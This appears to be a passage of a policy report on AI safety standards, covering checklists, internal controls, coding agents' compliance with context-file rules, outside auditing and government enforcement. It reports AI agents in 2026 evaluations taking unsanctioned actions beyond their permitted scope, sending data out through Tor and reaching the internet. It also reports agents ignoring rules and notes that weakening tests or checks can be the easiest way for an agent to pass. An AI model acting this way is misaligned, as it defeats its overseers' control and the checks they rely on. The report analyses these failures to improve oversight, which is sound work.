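| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One hospital in each of eight cities around the world | 101 hospitals in one Canadian province |
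| Introduction | Local study teams trained staff | Hospitals introduced it themselves, under a provincial policy |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |

The 2009 figures amount to 47 percent fewer deaths and 36 percent fewer complications, according to *Surgical checklists*. In Ontario, the death rate fell by only about 8 percent, which could be due to chance.

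One explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario completed the form without changing what they did. The figures showing that they used the checklist in nearly all operations came from the hospitals themselves. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in a commentary on the Ontario study that teams had probably not used it fully. In the 2009 study, observers recorded what teams did. Staff carried out all six of the basic safety measures tracked for 57 percent of patients, up from 34 percent.

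Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after adopting it. But complications also fell significantly in the richer hospitals of the 2009 study, so this is probably not the full explanation.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. Staff knew that researchers were watching, and other improvements could have happened at the same time. The Ontario study covered only the three months before and the three months after the change at each hospital. Its result is compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise.

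A trial in two Norwegian hospitals, published by Haugen and colleagues in 2015, dealt with some of these problems by randomising the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. So a checklist can work when hospitals introduce it carefully, but a mandate alone may not achieve much. The wider evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, distinguishes a direct effect, such as fewer infections because patients get antibiotics on time, from an indirect one, in which the checklist improves communication and attitudes to safety. The indirect effect depends much more on how people use the checklist.

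An AI company that requires a checklist should therefore measure whether staff did what each item requires, not just whether they ticked it. This is easy for the isolation rule, because a program can test the connection. It is much harder for an item such as "consider who might be harmed", because a thoughtful answer and a careless one can look alike in the records.

### Training, internal checks and speaking up

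Training can make the indirect effect more likely. In 2010 Neily and colleagues studied a programme that taught surgical teams in American veterans' hospitals to hold briefings guided by a checklist and to challenge each other when they saw a risk. Deaths fell by 18 percent in the 74 hospitals that had taken part and by 7 percent in the 34 that had not yet taken part. The researchers did not choose at random which hospitals went first, so the difference may have other causes. Still, practising these conversations with colleagues seems more promising than reading a code of ethics, which had no detectable effect on software developers in the ACM experiment.

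People who work with a gate every day may come to accept its weaknesses. Banks and other large companies deal with this by separating three jobs. The teams that do the work are responsible for following the rules. A risk function, under an executive who doesn't run those teams, sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. For the isolation rule, the risk function would decide which kinds of test may use the internet, and an auditor would try to start a test on a machine deliberately left online to see whether the gate blocks it. Internal auditors can see secrets that a company would hide from outsiders, but they are also its employees, so they need a board that will listen to unwelcome findings.

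A protected channel lets an employee take a concern to someone outside their own line of management, such as a board member, preferably anonymously. The Volkswagen engineers who objected to the test-evading software had raised their concerns only with management. Stubben and Welch found in 2020 that American companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later had fewer lawsuits and government fines. A busy hotline can therefore be a good sign, though companies with busy hotlines may be better run in other ways. An employer's own promise not to retaliate is weaker than legal protection, because employees have to trust the employer to keep it.

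### How an expert institute repaired its own practice

Staff who fear punishment after an accident may leave out details that would help prevent a repeat. In a blameless incident review, the company therefore looks for what made the mistake easy to make, not for someone to punish. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime.

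In its public account of its July 2026 testing incident, the AI Security Institute (AISI) takes much the same approach, naming no staff and looking for causes in decisions and settings. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which had detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

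The institute also found faults in the test. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made it appear to the agent that solving the task required going beyond its permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed clearly necessary with earlier models. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so a better prompt would not have been enough.

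The models also differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. These occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in twelve across all 122 runs.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber tests. With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened internet access in those tests, introduced live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and added checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. AISI describes these three main changes as one phase of continuing work. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR.

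The changes are promising because each addresses a cause that the institute had found. The principle behind them is also sound: a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, as AISI (2026) states in its later study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. To test the repairs, staff could imitate a misbehaving agent and record how soon the monitoring stops them.

### When AI agents write the code

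All these measures are meant for human developers, but at some companies AI agents now write most of the code. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Career incentives and training courses don't apply to agents, so developers mostly give them rules in a context file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session.

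*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that a typical set of instructions for a coding agent has 818 words, and that 79.3 percent of the projects have rules about the agent's own behaviour. Among the files with rules on writing tests, only 4.9 percent forbid the agent from weakening a test to make its code pass.

Agents follow many of these rules every time and never follow others. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected context files from real projects and the code changes agents made while each file was in force. For each rule, they used a language model to write a small program to detect whether a change complied. They could check 2,053 rules this way.

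On average, agents complied with a rule in 59.8 percent of the changes it applied to. They always followed 54.4 percent of the rules and never followed 37.3 percent, which left 8.3 percent that they followed only sometimes. Half of the rules applied to three changes or fewer, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely, but the pattern was nearly as strong among rules that applied to at least five changes.

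The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers inspected a sample of 94 checking programs and found that only 71 percent correctly tested the rule. Some were too strict, while others tended to report compliance when they found no evidence either way. The study also had to exclude rules that leave no trace in the finished code. For example, "Run the linter" tells the agent to use a program that looks for common errors, but the code doesn't show whether the agent did so. Many safety rules are like this because they concern how people or agents do the work.

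The wording of a rule can matter a great deal. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of a simple rule that required a particular comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. They added the rule to the context files for 86 programming tasks and ran each task three times with each version. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent followed the rule throughout.

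| Model | "Add…" | "Add…, because…" | "If you…, add…" | "Never… without…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Even the best combination failed in more than a fifth of sessions, although the rule takes no judgement to apply. People often write safety rules as prohibitions, the form that Sonnet 5 followed least. But the experiment tested only one sentence per style, so the difference may come from the particular sentence. The two open-weight models also ran in different software from the Claude models, which may explain part of their poor results.

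Agents may also never see a rule that is outside the context file. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 455 rules that 102 open-source communities had written about contributions made with AI. Agents looked up the files containing such rules on their own in only 3.5 percent of runs. Some communities ban these contributions, so an agent that follows the rule has to decline the work. Tsuchida and colleagues report that none of the four models tested ever complied with these bans, even with the exact text in the prompt. This is worrying for safety because stopping work is sometimes the most important instruction an agent has to follow.

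A context file is therefore a poor place for a rule that must never fail. Gates are more useful because they work the same way whoever wrote the code. If a company wants every change to pass the linter, the gate can run it even if the agent forgets. But the agent must not be able to edit the gate, the tests behind it or the list of permitted connections, because changing the check may be the easiest way to pass.

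More automation also gives the remaining people more to review. If agents produce ten times as much code and the same number of engineers must approve it, each engineer has a tenth of the time for each change, and approval can become a formality. Companies could reserve human approval for changes that affect security settings, monitoring or access to models, and leave routine changes to automated tests. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends several overlapping layers of control for AI agents but still calls human oversight a critical safeguard, particularly for actions that affect sensitive information or operational systems.

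Software can test a connection, withhold a key and reject faulty code without getting tired, but people still have to choose what it checks, decide on exceptions, investigate surprises and raise concerns that no check covers. Software can prompt some of this work. For example, if AISI's permission for internet access had expired whenever a more capable model arrived, someone would have had to reconsider it before testing Mythos 5.

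## Can outside auditors tell whether a standard is being followed?

A company may have excellent gates, checklists and internal auditors, but outsiders can't see them and have only the company's word that they work. An outside auditor can check for them if the company allows access. The value of the auditor's opinion then depends on how much access the company gave, and on who chose and paid the auditor.

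### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for groups that could carry them out. They therefore have a stake in the idea as well as unusual knowledge of it.

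One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. An auditor can be right about one part and still mislead people about the rest. In spring 2026, for example, an auditor who inspected only Anthropic's own computing clusters could have found outbound traffic blocked by default but missed the outside test machines that were online. A finding can also go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter or gives a model a new tool.

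The access an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The model can't help a novice make a weapon | Versions of the model without safeguards, and enough time and computing power to draw out its abilities |
| The safeguards block dangerous requests | The model as customers use it, and permission to attack it |
| Managers followed the release policy | Records of the decision, and interviews with the staff involved |
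| The model that passed the tests is the one on sale | A way to match the two, repeated after each update |
| The company has no undisclosed, more capable model | Records showing how it used all its computing power |

Showing that a company has no hidden model is especially hard because the auditor has to account for everything the company's chips did. The technology for this is immature, so most auditors would have to trust the company's figures.

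Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an auditor has accepted without verifying. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, through a programming interface; written statements from the company | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
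| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; internal records; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

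A clean report at level 1 means roughly that a competent team looked for a few weeks and found nothing alarming. Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they probably won't catch a company trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it described only level 1 as already achievable, and said levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

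They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR's later investigation of Anthropic's testing incidents has some features of level 2, such as staff interviews, but it covers a particular kind of failure, not the whole company.

### One claim, from weak to strong evidence

If a developer states that "access to model weights is restricted", an auditor first has to ask what "restricted" means, because a company that lets 2,000 employees copy the weights could still say it. A written policy would be easier to check if it limited access to staff who need the weights for their current job and ended that access when they change jobs or leave.

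The weakest evidence is the policy itself, or a signed statement from the head of security that staff follow it. Both show only what the company intends. Interviews add a little more, because an auditor who asks several engineers separately how they get access may hear about a shared account that the policy doesn't allow.

A list of everyone who has access is better, as long as the auditor takes it directly from the system and not from a copy the company prepared. Suppose the list has 500 accounts, and five belong to people who should have lost access. An auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has only about a 23 percent chance of finding any of the five. A simple program can find them all by comparing all 500 accounts with the personnel records.

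An auditor can compare the list of people allowed to open the weights with the access logs, which show who opened them. If the logs contain an account that isn't on the list, there is another way to reach the weights. The auditor can also test the restriction by storing a harmless dummy file next to the weights and trying to copy it from an ordinary employee's account. If the attempt fails, that is good evidence that the route is blocked, but not that routes the auditor didn't try are blocked too.

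All of this may concern only one copy of the weights. Developers can also keep copies in backups, research systems or a data centre that a customer controls, and a thief needs only the least protected one. The auditor therefore has to find out where the weights have gone. Finally, a dishonest company could edit its logs before handing them over. To rule this out, the auditor would need logs that nobody can change without leaving a trace, hardware checks and unannounced visits.

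A level 1 auditor would rely mostly on the policy, the signed statement and some interviews. At level 2 the auditor would examine records directly, at level 3 every important security control, and at level 4 the logging system itself. Even at level 4, the auditor would confirm only that the company limits access as it claims, not whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cover?

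Outside auditors have already certified some developers as meeting the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic received its certificate from Schellman, a private certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first certifier accredited for this standard by American, British and Dutch bodies.

Certification normally starts with a review of the company's documents. Auditors then interview staff and look at a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. They might pick a few AI systems and ask for each one's risk assessment and the name of the manager who approved it. They usually return every year for a smaller check and repeat the full assessment after three years.

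CEPA, a think tank in Washington, names Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists three audit programmes for its enterprise products, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The company may have obtained the certificate later, or for something the list doesn't cover.

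A certificate applies only to the activities or products within its scope, so buyers should check the scope before relying on it. Microsoft states that one of its certificates covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which gives business customers access to AI models. Microsoft 365 Copilot is audited separately, and customers can read its certificate and audit report online. Anthropic lists its certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and addresses its consumer products on another page.

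Even within that scope, the certificate is weak evidence about how a particular model behaves. The auditor can confirm that a company tested a model, recorded the results and had a manager accept the remaining risk, without finding out whether the test was any good. CEPA points out that certification doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

Anthropic already had its certificate when its models reached the internet during the 2026 tests. Schellman may still have done its work properly. A company with a sound management system can have one wrong setting on a partner's machine, and an auditor who samples paperwork is unlikely to find it.

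### What happens when companies choose their own auditors?

Companies usually choose and pay their own certifiers. The best evidence of how this can affect an audit comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must have outside auditors measure their emissions. In the trial, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

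| | Usual system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

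Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. The researchers had independent teams measure the same pollutants at the same places, and found that 29 percent of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The usual fee was often too low to pay for the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

Auditors in the trial system were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly in the trial, so the trial didn't simply attract more honest auditors. Gujarat already had strict rules on paper, but they hadn't been enough to prevent false reports. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate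 reports.

Average emissions from the factories in the trial then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories cut their emissions the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

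The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too. An evaluator who hopes a developer will hire it again, or give it early access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues called for the field to move away from direct payment by the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. A second team could also recheck some claims by rerunning a sample of a developer's safety tests or trying again to copy the dummy file.

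Other parts of the trial would be much harder to copy. Sulphur dioxide has an agreed unit and a legal limit, so when two readings differ widely, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied, whereas two experts could honestly disagree about whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The median recheck in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and an AI developer might have changed its model by then. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random. With only a few qualified AI auditors, random assignment could send a biology specialist to examine network security.

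The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished bad results. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, argues that outside testers of AI likewise "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what the testers find.

### New York's missing audits

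A government can require audits, as New York City did for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city department that enforces the law, explains that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

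The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, the second group's "impact ratio" is 30/50, or 0.6. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

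For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

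This doesn't prove that any employer broke the law, although it looks like mass disobedience. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Two employers could use the same program, but only the one that gave the program's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An employer without a published audit might also not use such software, or might have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

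The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they can't tell which employers are required to. Their sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate could differ for other kinds of jobs. Other researchers had found 116 published audits by November 2024, but that total doesn't show how many employers failed to comply either.

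The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A bad result could help someone sue for discrimination, which an employer might fear more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. If companies can withhold bad reports, the published audits can mislead the public even when the auditors are honest.

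In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The department agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

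An audit law for frontier AI could avoid some of these problems. Frontier developers are few and well known, so a regulator could list them and keep all the audit reports itself, including the unfavourable ones. Scope would still be a problem within each company, though, if the developer could decide which models and internal uses the auditor sees. New York's rules have a similar gap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify whether an auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

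### Too few auditors and a lot of secrets

Demand for AI auditors is growing quickly. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment are due to appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require developers to include outside evaluators in their development process, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for evaluators to have "employee-like access", according to Rubio-Licht.

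It is less clear who will do the audits. A full audit needs people who understand AI testing, computer security and company governance, and some also need specialists in fields such as biological weapons. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with shares in a company from leading its audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of its fees. There are so few frontier developers that a single contract could exceed that share of a specialist AI auditor's fees.

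Developers worry that an audit could leak model weights or training methods, and that an auditor who works for several developers could pass one company's ideas to another, even by accident. Companies in other industries routinely manage such risks. Before a merger, for instance, a buyer's "clean team" may study the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. AI developers could limit the risks by having auditors work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers.

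Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a developer that sees the questions could train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets one side test the other's model without either revealing its material, but so far only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Until such tools are ready, developers will refuse some requests for access. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing that if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion rather than leave the matter out.

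Investors could also demand audits. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that commit to long-term goals, has proposed AI safety standards to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release from 1 December.

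An exchange can enforce its rules by removing a company's shares from trading, which is more than the White House can do under the Joint Commitment. But a developer that disliked the standards could list its shares on a larger exchange instead. An examiner who only read the developer's policies would learn little more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier does. The examiner could learn more by testing the safeguards, but that would require much of the access that developers are still reluctant to give.

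## What can governments do when a developer breaks the rules?

A government can require developers to give that access by law, and punish those that refuse. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order them off the market and impose large fines. California can fine big developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, but the fines are small. The US federal government has no safety statute for frontier AI and has used export controls and consumer protection law instead. Britain has no such statute either, and depends on developers' cooperation.

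### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers that the Commission's AI Office has since gained.

The office can demand documents, including the reports that developers write on their models. If these don't settle a question, or if the office's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code if the office asks. If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to comply, add safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

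Before ordering anything, the office may start a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding, unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, and close the case.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if the developer supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

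Signing the Code of Practice doesn't exempt a developer from any of this, but it has some benefits. The Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories. Developers that haven't signed, the most prominent of which is Meta, can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

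According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the European Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

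In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's testing incidents. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions included how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

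Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which will be an obstacle to any case. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when it escaped. Reading the law narrowly would exclude some of the most dangerous work developers do, but reading it broadly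 might discourage them from running tests that reveal dangerous abilities. The Commission could avoid discouraging them by making clear that it objects to poor containment, not to the tests.

Enforcement may also be slow. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's early work under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

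### California and the states that followed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

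SB 53 lets companies choose their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that legislators took this approach because acting too early might entrench rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may not qualify, so developers might not have had to report several of the 2026 testing incidents. *Trust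 but Verify* recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. SB 53 gives less protection to an engineer who works on something else and notices a problem, though California's general whistleblower law may help.

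Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's fines, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

The first public accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, Fortune reported in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring protection against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only to models that could also act independently over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

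The dispute shows that a law requiring companies to follow their own rules also gives them a reason to keep those rules vague.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, follows much the same model. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi and her co-authors write that Illinois also has a framework inspired by SB 53.

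### The US federal government

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports an analysis that describes the result as licensing in practice.

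Export controls gave the government a way to take a model off the market quickly, which California lacks. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, whereas the EU may need months to reach a decision that can survive in court. But nobody designed export controls as a safety standard. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Unless officials say what they are looking for, developers cannot know which precautions would prevent a similar order, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat competitors alike.

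The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has also begun to act. It demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. This could cover a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have, even if the promise was voluntary. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order on the company's future conduct, and breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. A developer that promises nothing has less to fear from this power, so it works best alongside a law that requires companies to publish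 what they do.

### Britain's missing statute

Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testers, but it cannot compel a company to give it a model, so its access is fragile. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic had separately released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand.

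Existing British laws cover some uses of AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the overall picture "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates regulation.

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which gives a more specific list of ten gaps. The table compares them with what EU law and California's SB 53 provide.

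| Gap in British law | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Law defines systemic risk; developers set their own limits | Law defines catastrophic risk; developers set their own limits |
| Power to demand access to models | Yes | No |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Commission can appoint experts | Developers disclose how they used outside evaluators |
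| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Partly; lawyers dispute how far the law reaches before release | Frameworks must cover internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | Code signatories report to the AI Office | Public report by the day of release |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes | Yes, with a narrow definition |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Yes | No |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No separate regime | No separate regime |
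| Liability and redress | Product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 | SB 53 gives victims no right to sue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Confidential reporting tool and general EU protections | Yes, mainly for staff who manage risks |

EU rules address most of the gaps at least partly, but neither the EU nor California has special rules for releasing open weights, which is the hardest decision to undo. The committee does not think any single law would be enough. Besides targeted rules, it suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm would still apply when technology changes, but courts would have to work out what it requires.

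### When does it pay to comply?

A company that cares only about money will comply if

*C* < *p* × *F* + *L*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that a regulator detects and punishes a breach, *F* is the fine, and *L* is the average cost of everything else that may follow, such as lost customers, lawsuits or an order to withdraw a model. Gary Becker, an economist, set out the basic reasoning in 1968 for crime in general. The example of two developers earlier used the same condition without *L*.

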